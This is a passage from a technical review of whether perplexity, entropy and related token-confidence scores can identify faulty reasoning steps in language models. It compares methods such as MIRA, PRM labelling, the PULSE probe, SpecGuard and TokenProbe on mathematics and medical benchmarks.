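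where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.530 corresponds to a ratio of about 0.1, 0.612 to about 0.4, and 0.689 to about 0.7. The ratio of 2.33 that Dalal and colleagues suggest for a good PRM would require an AUROC of 0.95.

So their guess about the ratio looks right, even for the perplexity of the new step alone. The earlier calculations with their model showed that a ratio this low makes selection weak but not harmful. With one sound and one faulty candidate, an AUROC of 0.612 means choosing the sound one about 61% of the time. This assumes that the ranking works as well between candidates for the same next step as it does across a dataset of easy and hard problems, which Ma and colleagues didn't test.

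### MIRA and the position of a step

Ma and colleagues think that a step score should take account of what follows. Their adjustment, Markovian Intrinsic Reward Adjustment (MIRA), starts at the end of a finished trace and passes scores backwards. If $s_i$ is the original score of step $i$, the adjusted value is

$$Q_i = s_i + \gamma\,Q_{i+1}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1 and the value after the last step is zero. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. A step that leads to confident later steps gains from them, and a step that leads to confusion gains less. The algorithm then rescales the values within each trace.

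The table gives perplexity's AUROC before and after the adjustment.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH500 | MinervaMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.612 → 0.709 | 0.578 → 0.644 | 0.530 → 0.645 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.657 → 0.593 | 0.638 → 0.628 | 0.575 → 0.608 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.689 → 0.617 | 0.564 → 0.545 | 0.540 → 0.584 |

MIRA clearly improved the AUROC for Qwen. For the other two models, it lowered the AUROC on GSM8K and MATH500 but raised it on MinervaMATH. Across all six scores that Ma and colleagues tried, MIRA raised the AUROC in 68.5% of cases.

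Some or all of the gain may be unrelated to the model's confidence. Perplexity-based scores in this study are always positive, so each step gets a larger sum than the steps after it. For example, if three steps each have an original score of 1 and $\gamma$ is 1, their adjusted values are 3, 2 and 1. The last step looks the worst, although the model was equally confident in all three. If errors tend to come late in a solution, a score will detect some of them just by falling from step to step.

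In one of the paper's examples, John drives away from home for three hours at 60 miles per hour, turns round, and covers 135 miles of the way back. Qwen calculates each distance correctly but then adds them, concluding in step 7 that he is 315 miles from home, when the answer is 45. The PRM labels only this last step as faulty. Step 7's original score was above the cut-off that Ma and colleagues had chosen for the whole dataset, so perplexity missed the error. The adjusted score fell just below its own cut-off, but MIRA would have given the last step the lowest score whatever the model's probabilities had been. The original score for step 7 was also already the lowest of the seven, so perplexity had ranked the steps correctly and only the cut-off was wrong.

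The faulty step is also the last one in the printed MATH500 example. In both examples, the adjusted scores match a logistic function of the plain, undiscounted sum rather than the rescaling in the published algorithm. This difference doesn't change the order of steps within a trace, but it can change how steps from different traces compare, and therefore the AUROC.

Two simple tests could show how much of MIRA's gain comes from position. One is to give every step the same original score, apply MIRA and compute the AUROC. If Qwen still reaches about 0.7 on GSM8K, position explains the result. The other is to shuffle the original scores within each trace before applying MIRA, which preserves the trace's overall confidence but removes any link between scores and particular steps.

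The third test is to compare only steps with the same step number, as Theron did for stated confidence. For MIRA, it would make sense to also match steps by how many steps remain, because the sum runs to the end of the trace. Ma and colleagues report none of these controls.

Position matters for unadjusted scores too. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured the average gap between a confidence score based on log-probabilities and the share of traces that ended in a right answer. The gap was 0.186 at the first step and 0.312 at the eighth. The same level of confidence therefore means different things at different points in a trace, and pooling all the steps hides this difference.

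Even if the gain is real, MIRA can't guide a search as it runs, because it needs the steps that come after the one it scores. A search could finish every candidate trace before choosing a step, but it would then lose the advantage that made perplexity attractive, which is that it takes little compute. MIRA is better suited to finding likely errors in a finished solution.

### A reported agreement of 0.90

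Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection*, report a result that seems to contradict all this. They took 8,000 solutions to MATH500 problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and scored every step by its average log-probability, which ranks steps exactly as perplexity does. They found an agreement of 0.9022 between this ranking and that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the same PRM that Ma and colleagues used, and they conclude that log-probabilities reliably identify good steps.

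The measure is normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which comes from research on search engines. It was designed to check whether a list puts the most relevant results near the top. Here the list contains reasoning steps in order of log-probability, and the PRM's score serves as relevance. In the usual form, with $g_i$ the PRM's score for the step in place $i$ and $k$ the number of places considered,

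$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

nDCG is a weighted sum over the ranked steps, divided by the same sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking gets 1. The weight is 1 for the step in first place, 0.5 for the step in third and 0.29 for the step in tenth.

Unlike a correlation, nDCG isn't zero for a random order. Suppose a solution has ten steps, of which the PRM scores eight at 1 and two at 0.2. The best order puts the two faulty steps last and has a DCG of 4.07. A random order averages 3.82, which gives an nDCG of 0.94, so an nDCG of 0.90 would be worse than chance in this example. Even the worst order, with both faulty steps first, gets 0.80.

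The random baseline depends heavily on details such as the PRM's scores and the cut-off $k$. If the PRM scored five of the ten steps at 1 and five at 0, a random order would average 0.77, and 0.90 would be good. In the first example, counting only the top three places lowers the random average to 0.84. Wang and colleagues don't give $k$, the formula for the gain or a random baseline, so we can't tell whether 0.90 reflects any agreement. Their model solves about 86% of MATH problems, so most of its steps are probably sound and the baseline is probably high.

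The result is also compatible with the much lower figure from Ma and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of 0.24 with the same PRM on the same problems. The models differed, but a ranking only slightly better than random could produce both numbers.

Wang and colleagues have better evidence from a training experiment, in which they fine-tuned the model to solve problems within a shorter limit of 4,000 tokens. When they cut off the model's correct solutions at this limit, about 29% failed the automatic check. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards or penalises all the steps in a solution together, so it would penalise good steps in a solution that ran out of space. They therefore used confidence to choose which steps to train on. In correct solutions, training ignored the 30% of steps with the lowest log-probability, and in failed ones it ignored the 30% with the highest.

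Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 54.5% with this method, 53.4% when the ignored steps were chosen at random, and 53.6% when training ignored no steps. Choosing steps by confidence beat choosing them at random on all five benchmarks, so confidence must contain some useful information about steps. The gain was small, though, and came from a single base model. It also may not come from ignoring faulty steps, because Wang and colleagues expected low-confidence steps in correct solutions to include detours and repeated checks, which are often sound but unnecessary.

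### What labels from a PRM can show

It is practical to label thousands of steps with a PRM, and the labels help test whether perplexity could replace that PRM. If perplexity and the PRM rank steps very differently, a search will make different choices depending on which it uses. But the PRM's labels can't show which is right when they disagree.

If the PRM makes mistakes at random, perplexity will look worse than it is. Let $a$ be the share of steps labelled sound that really are sound, and $b$ the share of steps labelled faulty that really are faulty. If the mistakes are unrelated to perplexity, then

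$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} - 0.5 = (a + b - 1)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

If 98% of the steps labelled sound are sound and 60% of those labelled faulty are faulty, a true AUROC of 0.70 would be measured as 0.62, about what Ma and colleagues found for Qwen on GSM8K. Labels could easily be this inaccurate on easy problems, because when real errors are rare, even a few mislabelled sound steps make up a large share of those labelled faulty.

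The PRM's mistakes could also favor perplexity. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a PRM may give a moderate score to a step with a critical error because the surrounding steps look plausible. If the generating model also gives such steps high probability, perplexity and the PRM will make the same mistakes, and their agreement will make perplexity look more accurate than it is.

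The cut-off also matters, because a PRM scores each step between 0 and 1 and somebody has to decide which scores count as faulty. In Qwen's GSM8K solutions, Ma and colleagues counted 17 wrong steps and 122 uncertain ones. For Mistral on MinervaMATH, they counted 371 correct steps, 1,130 wrong ones and 2,322 uncertain ones. Most of Mistral's labels on that set therefore depend on how the test treats uncertain steps.

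Ma and colleagues tested their PRM's labels indirectly. They ranked the six confidence scores by how well they matched the labels, and again by how well they picked one of six finished solutions. On average, the two rankings put only 48% of pairs in the same order, which the paper calls reasonable agreement, but unrelated rankings would agree on about half. The score that best matched the labels was also the best at picking solutions in only one of nine cases, fewer than the one in six expected by chance. These results don't support the labels, but they don't prove the labels are bad either, because picking a finished solution is a different task and several of the scores were nearly tied.

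Better automatic labels are now available. The standard test of a labeller is ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions in which human annotators marked the first error. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the labeller finds the exact first error and the share of correct solutions that it recognises as correct (*Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, 2026). *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an F1 of 85.2 for a 4-billion-parameter PRM, higher than that of a 72-billion-parameter PRM from the family that Ma and colleagues used.

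General-purpose models can also be good at finding faulty steps. Theron tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 200 ProcessBench solutions before using it as a judge. It found the exact first error in 85 of 100 faulty solutions and accepted 97 of 100 correct ones. The judge had reference solutions, which make errors easier to find. Repeating the perplexity test with labels of this quality would be straightforward.

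### Tests on human labels

ProcessBench also lets researchers test confidence directly against human judgement. However, *ProcessBench* (2024) warns that some labels may be wrong, especially on Olympiad-level problems, and that the solutions its annotators discarded may have been unusually hard. The errors in the remaining solutions may also be easier to find than those of current models. *OPV* (2025) notes that the solutions came from models that don't reason at length before answering and tend to make more elementary mistakes.

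Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, used about 2,500 of these problems to study entropy in five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They left out everything after the first error, so that earlier mistakes wouldn't affect the results. They then tested whether entropy fell more at sound steps than at faulty ones, measuring the fall from one step to the next as

$$\Delta H_t = H_{t-1} - H_t$$

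where $H_t$ is the average entropy over the tokens of step $t$. The AUROC was between 0.489 and 0.531, which is no better than guessing for practical purposes. The average fall at sound steps differed from that at faulty steps by at most 0.12 standard deviations, and researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect.

This is the clearest negative result based on human labels, but it concerns changes in entropy, not its level. Suppose three steps have average entropies of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.25. Entropy rises at the third step, so that step counts as suspicious, although the model was nearly as confident in it as in the second. Ma and colleagues tested both measures and found a large difference. For Llama on GSM8K, the level of entropy had an AUROC of 0.670, compared with 0.505 for the change. The failure of entropy changes on ProcessBench is therefore weak evidence about whether the level, or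 perplexity, would fail too.

Wei and colleagues computed the levels but give classification results only for the changes. They also report that average entropy over the course of a trace differed between correct and incorrect solutions, but this compares whole traces rather than individual steps.

Another limitation is that Wei and colleagues measured their five models' uncertainty when reading ProcessBench solutions, which other models had written. A model's uncertainty about another model's solution may differ from its uncertainty while writing its own. A better test would have people label the model's own steps, but these labels would be useful only for that model, which may be why researchers so often use a PRM.

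### Finding the first error in a response

Comparing steps within one response controls for question difficulty, since every step belongs to the same question. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, ran such a test on responses that contained an error. They flagged the most uncertain 10% or 20% of places in each response and checked how often the flags located the first wrong step. Random flags should locate it roughly 10% or 20% of the time, respectively.

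On mathematics, the average negative log-probability located the error in 10% to 16% of responses at the first cut-off and in 19% to 32% at the second, depending on the model. On logic puzzles, the ranges were 10% to 20% and 26% to 39%. So perplexity contains some information about where a response goes wrong, though almost none for Mistral on mathematics.

In all six combinations of model and task, using only the least likely token of each step worked a little better than averaging over the step's tokens. At the 10% cut-off on mathematics, for example, the rate for Llama rose from 15% to 19%. Averaging seems to hide some of the tokens that matter.

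Wen and colleagues got much better results by adding a small disturbance to the embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model, and measuring how much the probability of each written token changed. Tokens that depend on a weak inference should be more sensitive to the disturbance. In one example, Llama had to track players who swap positions on a football team. It wrote that Claire was now the left midfielder when she should have been the right midfielder, and the word "left" was unusually sensitive.

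The best version chose the disturbance that most reduced the probability of the whole response. It located the first error in 34% to 45% of the mathematics responses at the 10% cut-off, and in 50% to 59% at the 20% cut-off. The method needs no training, takes one extra forward pass and one backward pass, and, unlike MIRA, does not automatically favor early steps. It is better evidence than MIRA that a model's own computations contain information that perplexity does not capture.

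### Factual errors in medicine and biology

Most of these tests use mathematics, where a faulty step usually involves bad logic or arithmetic. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, looked at factual mistakes instead. They had Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answer medical entrance exam questions and a set of harder biology questions, then tested several scores on the individual steps.

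They also trained a small probe, PULSE, on about 4,300 labelled steps, all from medical questions. PULSE measures how much the direction and size of a step's hidden states change between the model's middle and late layers, and uses this to estimate the probability that the step contains a factual error.

| Score | Qwen, medicine | Qwen, biology | Llama, medicine | Llama, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
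| Perplexity | 0.611 | 0.478 | 0.531 | 0.609 |
| Entropy | 0.626 | 0.470 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
| Chain-of-embedding | 0.656 | 0.644 | 0.602 | 0.726 |
| PULSE probe | 0.739 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.793 |

Perplexity's AUROC was again around 0.6 at best, and for Qwen on biology it was slightly worse than guessing. Perplexity worked better on medicine for Qwen but on biology for Llama. The probe did much better in every column, including on biology, which wasn't in its training data. This agrees with the earlier results for ReProbe. Chain-of-embedding also beat perplexity in all four columns, so here the hidden states were more useful than the output probabilities even without any training.

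Perplexity thresholds transferred poorly between subjects. Zhao and colleagues chose a threshold on medical questions and applied it to Qwen's biology answers, where it detected only 1.4% of the factual errors. A system that reacts to high perplexity would therefore need labelled data to set a new threshold for each subject.

The labels are better than a PRM's in some ways. A GPT model, given the correct answer, first labelled each step. Two graduate students then checked every solution with a wrong final answer against medical or biological references and corrected the labels. They also checked about 400 steps sampled from solutions with correct answers, and found that more than 95% of the labels were right. The students worked on separate questions, so we don't know how often they would have disagreed.

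But these labels mark whether a step states something false, not whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. A valid inference from a false premise counts as correct unless the step itself states something false, and a step that repeats an earlier false claim counts as another error. In one example, Qwen wrote that blood flow in the veins of the leg is triphasic, a pattern typical of arteries, and then invented a mechanism to explain it. Both steps counted as errors, as did a third that repeated the claim. A test that stopped at the first error, like the one by Wei and colleagues, would count only one.

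Zhao and colleagues also used the probe to decide when a model should look up facts and rewrite a step. On clinical cases from a medical journal, Qwen answered 50.3% of questions correctly without lookups, 55.3% with lookups at random steps, and 58.8% with about three lookups per question at steps chosen by the probe. DRAGIN, an existing system that looks up facts when token entropy is high, reached 53.7% with almost six lookups per question. It also writes its search queries differently, so entropy may not be the only reason it did worse than random timing.

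## What moves a step's perplexity besides correctness

Suppose a model writes a 40-token step with one wrong digit, which had a probability of 0.3 where the right digit would have had 0.9. The error lowers the step's average log-probability by $\ln(0.9/0.3)/40$, or 0.027. Another version of the step has the right digit but two slightly unusual words, each with a probability of 0.2 where the usual word would have had 0.8. These words don't make the step wrong, but they lower the average by $2\ln(0.8/0.2)/40$, or 0.069. Perplexity therefore favours the faulty version. The ranking would reverse only if the wrong digit had a probability below about 0.056.

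A real error can be a single wrong digit. *From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) includes a solution in which a small model adds 175, 140 and 280 and writes 535 instead of 595. Even the PRM that checked the solution gave this step 0.9615, almost the same as the 0.9621 it gave each of the correct steps before it.

Longer steps make a single error harder to see. Suppose harmless variation gives each token's log-probability a standard deviation of $s$, independently of the other tokens. Over $m$ tokens, the average then has a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{m}$, while an error that costs one token $d$ lowers the average by only $d/m$. The ratio of the quality gap to the noise is

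$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} = \frac{d}{s\sqrt{m}}$$

Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, report an $s$ of about 0.38 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. For the wrong digit in the example, this gives a ratio of 0.92 in a 10-token step and 0.46 in a 40-token step. A ratio of 0.46 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.63, within the range Ma and colleagues measured. The match is only rough support for this explanation, since neighbouring tokens aren't independent and errors vary in size.

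### Many wordings for one meaning

Language models assign probability to strings, and several strings can have the same meaning. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) studied this problem in multiple-choice questions. If "computer" is the listed answer, a model may put much of its probability on "PC", which is equally right but isn't listed. The right answer can then score below a wrong one that has no synonyms.

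The same can happen with reasoning steps. Suppose a model gives a correct step a total probability of 60%, split equally among five wordings at 12% each, and gives a faulty step 40% in a single wording. A search would sample the correct step more often but reject it, because the faulty step's wording has a higher probability. Perplexity averages this penalty over the step's tokens, but in a 40-token step the split still adds $\ln(5)/40$, or 0.040, to the log perplexity, which is more than the wrong digit adds.

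Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by weighing each answer against how likely it is in that type of task generally, an idea close to mutual information scoring. The later paper *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) adds that competition between synonyms sometimes can't change which answer ranks first. If the two best answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.30, all other strings together have at most 0.15. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second answer, its total would be only 0.45. This argument rarely applies to reasoning steps, because a 40-token step with an average log-probability of −0.2 per token has a probability of about 1 in 3,000, which leaves nearly all the probability on other strings.

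Familiarity affects a step's perplexity beyond the choice of words. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares the step perplexity of solutions by people and by language models. The model-written steps were more predictable under all three scoring models, and rewriting the human solutions in a different style didn't close the gap. Some of the gap could come from differences in correctness. The gap should also matter less in a search, where one model usually writes all the candidates, but a step could still score badly because its approach is unusual.

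### Length, format and repetition

Chegini and Feizi found that longer steps tend to have a higher average probability per token, probably because the opening words make the rest easier to predict. Longer solutions didn't follow this pattern in one comparison by Zeng and colleagues, where all four models had higher perplexity on AIME than on MATH, although their AIME solutions were nearly twice as long or more. AIME problems are harder, which may explain the difference, but no simple correction for length would work for both steps and solutions.

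Format also has a large effect on perplexity. Zeng and colleagues took 20 solutions by Qwen3, half with right answers and half with wrong, and labelled the most and least confident ten-token passages in each. Symbolic content, such as part of an equation, made up 98% of the most confident passages and 4% of the least confident. Hesitation and repetition, such as "Hmm, that seems complicated", made up 57% of the least confident. A step written mostly in symbols therefore tends to have lower perplexity than one that explains the same reasoning in prose.

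Restating the question tends to lower a step's perplexity, because a model can usually predict the rest of a sentence it is copying. Suppose a 20-token calculation has an average log-probability of −0.30 per token, which gives a perplexity of 1.35. If the model first repeats 20 tokens of the question at −0.01 each, the average for the whole step is −0.155 and its perplexity falls to 1.17, even though the calculation is no better. A search guided by perplexity alone would therefore favor the padded step. Guided by Gut's novelty term works against this kind of padding.

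### Position and earlier errors

The same word can be likely at one point in a trace and very unlikely at another. In one solution that Zeng and colleagues analyse, the model writes "Wait" 17 times. The first, at token 54, comes when the model rechecks its reading of the problem, and has a log-probability 0.47 standard deviations above the solution's average. Another, at token 1,273, is 4.13 standard deviations below average. It comes after the model has found and checked the right answer, and leads to about 700 more tokens of checking. The late doubts were unnecessary but not false, so the low log-probability there indicated wasted effort rather than an error. A search that avoided such turns would save tokens, but it might also discard a necessary late correction.

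An early error can lower the perplexity of later errors, because perplexity measures how well a step fits the text before it, including any mistakes there. Once a trace for the canteen problem falsely states that 30 students are in the classroom, "40 − 30 = 10 students are in the canteen" is easy to predict. If the search keeps a faulty trace past the round in which the error occurs, the later steps may have ordinary perplexity. When the search scores the whole text, the penalty for the original error also shrinks as the trace grows, because it is averaged over more text.

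There is less evidence for this cause than for the others. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) warns that low entropy can reflect "premature commitment to an incorrect path", but this is a caution about interpretation, not a measurement. Zeng and colleagues note that repeated errors can be easy to predict, and that the relation between confidence and correctness can reverse after a change in training, as they saw when they fine-tuned models on shortened solutions.

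### Points where the reasoning branches

Some tokens are uncertain because there are several good ways to continue. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured entropy at more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. Just over half had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was almost certain what came next. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a coin toss between two tokens. The words with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Word endings and parts of formulas had some of the lowest.

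To test whether this uncertainty is useful, they changed the sampling temperature separately for tokens above and below the 0.672 threshold. Lowering it at the high-entropy tokens, which makes the model pick its most likely token more often, hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy tokens gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense. So the model benefits from sampling among several possible tokens at these points.

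A step's perplexity also rises when it contains points with several good continuations. At a temperature of 1, the average negative log-probability of a sampled token equals the entropy at that position. If a 40-token step contains two points with five good, equally likely options each, they lower its average log-probability by $2\ln(5)/40$, or 0.080, whichever options the model takes. A candidate step that only restates earlier work avoids this reduction because it makes no such choices. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about whole solutions, noting that a good solution that involves several difficult choices may have the same average entropy as a routine one.

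Later work disputes how many high-entropy tokens are real decisions. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies planning tokens by their function and finds that most have high entropy, but that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. Many of the others only vary the phrasing or the details of a calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model splitting probability between "company" and "company's", when the choice doesn't change the reasoning. It proposes substituting a token, letting the model continue, and checking whether the outcome changes. This is a better test of whether a token is a decision, but it takes far more computation than reading a probability.

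Findings also differ somewhat on where the branches are. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), the most common branching tokens are digits, variables and operators such as "=", and 83% of the branching points on AIME24 come during or just after a key reasoning step. This may not contradict Wang and colleagues, who ranked tokens by average entropy. An equals sign is usually predictable, but it appears so often that even rare uncertainty could put it high on a list of counts.

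A high-entropy token raises a step's perplexity whether it is a strategic choice or a choice between synonyms. The difference hardly matters for a search, because neither kind of choice indicates an error.

### A theorem about copying

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove that a confident model must make some mistakes that barely affect perplexity. The proof covers most Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It considers a model whose task is to copy a string of bits, so the input 01010 followed by a stop mark should produce 01010. The model always writes its most probable bit.

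Suppose there is an endless string whose opening bits the model can copy correctly at any length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. Then for any small margin $\epsilon$ and any sufficiently large length $N$, there is another string $\beta_N$ that the model copies wrongly, even though

$$\log \text{PPL}(\beta_N) < -\log(1-\gamma) + \epsilon$$

The right-hand side is the highest possible log-perplexity of the string the model copies correctly, plus the margin. If the model copies that string with complete certainty, the log-perplexity of the string it fails to copy approaches zero as $N$ grows.

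The proof uses an earlier result that a Transformer's predictions hardly change when a small enough fraction of a long input changes. Suppose the model copies a string well, and one bit of that string is then flipped. If the string is long enough, the model still writes the original version, which is now wrong. The model assigns a low probability to the correct bit at the flipped position, but perplexity averages this one failure over $N$ positions.

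Veličković and colleagues tested this with a string of zeros and a second string that was identical except for a final 1. They used a small Transformer trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model. As the strings got longer, both models' predictions for the two inputs became more alike. The probability of copying the zeros stayed high at most lengths and the probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, yet the two perplexities moved closer together. Gemma showed the same trend, though its results were noisy, partly because it sometimes predicted a stop before the end of the string.

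The perplexities are nearly equal because perplexity depends on an average over tokens. If the correct final bit has a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6 to the total negative log-probability. That raises the average by 0.115 over 40 tokens, which is easy to see, but by only 0.001 over 4,000. The theorem gives no reason to expect a problem at any particular length, so it is only indirectly relevant to short steps. It is more relevant to scores that average over a whole text.

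The model's failure to react to the changed bit doesn't depend on averaging, and it may matter more for search. Veličković and colleagues compute the perplexity of the correct copy, but a search scores the text the model writes. Here the model writes the original string and assigns a high probability to every bit. The wrong copy therefore has lower perplexity than the correct one, and it contains no unlikely token that would reveal the error. Something similar could happen if a model failed to react to a small but important word in a long problem, although the theorem doesn't show how often this happens with real problems.

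A second argument in the paper doesn't involve averaging over tokens at all. If a model makes yes-or-no predictions with accuracy $a$ and always gives its choice a probability of $1-\gamma$, its log-perplexity on the correct answers is

$$-a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

When choosing between two options, a model that is right 80% of the time with 70% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.53. One that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence has a log-perplexity of 0.70, which is worse even though the model is more accurate. This is a good reason not to choose between models by perplexity alone, but a search normally compares candidates scored by one model.

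### Averaging over fewer tokens

If harmless tokens hide the important ones, one remedy is to leave out some of the harmless ones. *GUT* (2026), for instance, averages over short windows and then uses only certain positions in the step, on the grounds that a plain average misses local uncertainty. The two versions of the opening step show how much the choice of tokens matters. Suppose 12 of the 40 tokens are mathematical, and every token except the wrong digit and the two unusual words has a probability above 0.3.

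| Score | Right digit, two unusual words | Wrong digit, usual words | Version preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | lowered by 0.069 | lowered by 0.027 | Faulty |
| Average over mathematical tokens | unchanged | lowered by 0.092 | Sound |
| Probability of the least likely token | 0.2 | 0.3 | Faulty |

*Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes STEER, a system that has a small model write the steps and calls in a larger one when confidence in the latest step is low. STEER measures confidence by averaging the highest raw score before the softmax at each token, rather than the log-probability. When the task is mathematics, it averages only over mathematical tokens. With Gemma 3 models of 4 and 12 billion parameters, STEER averaged 44.9% on three sets of mathematics problems. The larger model alone had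 the same average but used about 22% more computation.

Lee and colleagues also report a 20% relative accuracy gain on AIME over a larger Qwen model (from 8.3% to 10.0%, or about two questions out of 120), with 48% less computation. More importantly, they never compare using only mathematical tokens with using all tokens, so the gain from leaving out the others is unknown. They found that the highest raw score generally worked better than entropy or the highest probability, but that comparison only tests how to score a token. A follow-up for questions about tables, *Rethinking Stepwise Model Routing* (2026), keeps the other tokens but averages them separately from those that match the table.

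Purohit and colleagues use the least likely token instead. Their method, SpecGuard, has a small model draft 16 versions of each step and picks the one most similar to the rest. SpecGuard then accepts that step or has a larger model rewrite it, based on the lowest token log-probability in the step and a score for how strongly each token attends to the problem and the earlier steps. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

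| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model alone | 83.0% | 94.7% | 66.8% | 40.6% |
| Lowest log-probability only | 83.2% | 94.5% | 67.5% | 39.7% |
| Lowest log-probability and attention | 85.4% | 95.8% | 69.4% | 41.2% |

Without the attention score, the method was about as accurate as the larger model alone. In the combined score, raising the weight on log-probability from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered accuracy on all four sets. Purohit and colleagues don't compare the lowest log-probability with the average, so this experiment can't show whether using the lowest is better. Wen and colleagues did compare them, and the lowest did slightly better.

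Scoring a step by its lowest token log-probability also penalizes long steps, because they have more chances to include an unlikely token. In the Qwen3 model that Zeng and colleagues measured, about 0.7% of tokens had a log-probability below −2. If these tokens were scattered at random, 7% of 10-token steps and 26% of 40-token steps would contain at least one.

Zeng and colleagues compare their score, TokenProbe, with perplexity, but on whole solutions. TokenProbe is the share of tokens whose log-probability is above the solution's average. It depends on how the uncertainty is distributed across tokens, not on how much there is. If 90% of a solution's tokens have a log-probability of −0.01 and the rest −2, TokenProbe is 90%. If half are at −0.1 and half at −0.3, it is 50%, although the two solutions have almost the same perplexity.

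| Model | Accuracy | Perplexity | TokenProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 43.8% | 1.319 | 0.727 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 54.7% | 1.353 | 0.742 |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.7% | 1.189 | 0.774 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8% | 1.124 | 0.838 |

TokenProbe ranks all four models in order of accuracy, while perplexity puts the first two in the wrong order. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the DeepSeek model's generally lower token probabilities, which TokenProbe corrects for by comparing each token with the average for its solution. But when one model scores every candidate, a uniform shift doesn't change the ranking. A more relevant test compared solutions to the same problem by the same model. TokenProbe still predicted correctness after controlling for length, repetition and average log-probability, so it adds some information that perplexity lacks.

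Whether it would help with single steps is less clear. Zeng and colleagues treat the most confident passages as the core of a solution, while Wang and colleagues found that the uncertain tokens set its direction. Both may be partly right. Deleting the most confident fifth of the reasoning before the model answered again lowered accuracy on MATH by 2.6%, compared with 1.1% for random passages, so the model does rely on them. But when Zeng and colleagues labelled passages, they classed 27 of the 100 least confident as decisive reasoning, and only 1 of the 100 most confident.

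## Is confidence more reliable over a whole trace than over one step?

In a 40-token step, unusual wording can raise perplexity more than a real error does. Much of this variation should average out over a trace of thousands of tokens, but that helps only if the model is less confident throughout wrong traces. If a wrong trace differs from a right one by a single digit, averaging over more tokens makes the digit's effect even harder to detect.

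Suppose tokens in wrong traces have a log-probability that is lower by $\delta$ on average, and harmless variation has a standard deviation of $s$ per token. Over $m$ independent tokens, the ratio of the quality gap to the noise is

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} = \frac{\delta\sqrt{m}}{s}$$

With a $\delta$ of 0.02 and the $s$ of 0.38 that Zeng and colleagues reported, the ratio is 0.33 for a 40-token step (an AUROC of 0.59) and 1.66 for a 1,000-token trace (an AUROC of 0.88). Real tokens aren't independent, so the true improvement would be smaller.

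Kang and colleagues argue that confidence stays lower in wrong traces, because an early mistake also lowers confidence in the steps that follow. In their example, one solution to a quadratic equation has a mistake in its first step but correct calculations after that. Its later steps had lower self-certainty than those of a correct solution, but similar perplexity. This is a single example, and the two solutions used different methods, but it suggests that averaging over a long trace may help self-certainty more than perplexity.

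Finished traces have two other advantages. They include an answer, so a score can use the model's confidence in it. Selecting among them also takes only one choice. If a search makes ten choices in a row, each with a 90% chance of keeping a trace that can still succeed, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time.

The main disadvantage of choosing among complete traces is that the choice comes too late to correct a bad first step. Suppose one first step in ten is sound, half of the traces that begin with a sound step succeed, and the rest fail. Each trace has a 5% chance of success, so 44% of sets of 16 traces contain no right answer. But 16 first steps have an 81% chance of including at least one sound one. If the search could identify that step, all the remaining computation could go to continuing from it.

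Finished traces can also differ greatly in length, which can bias confidence scores. Huang and colleagues found that total log-probability can favour short responses. Averages can favour long ones. When Kang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, longer responses scored better on every measure they plotted except self-certainty. Perplexity also favoured responses that never reached an answer, many of which were repetitive or rambling.

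### Confidence in the final answer

An early method used only the model's confidence in its answer. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave models a question without asking for reasoning. They took the ten most likely first tokens and let the model continue each one greedily. They scored each path by the gap between the two highest token probabilities, averaged over the answer's tokens.

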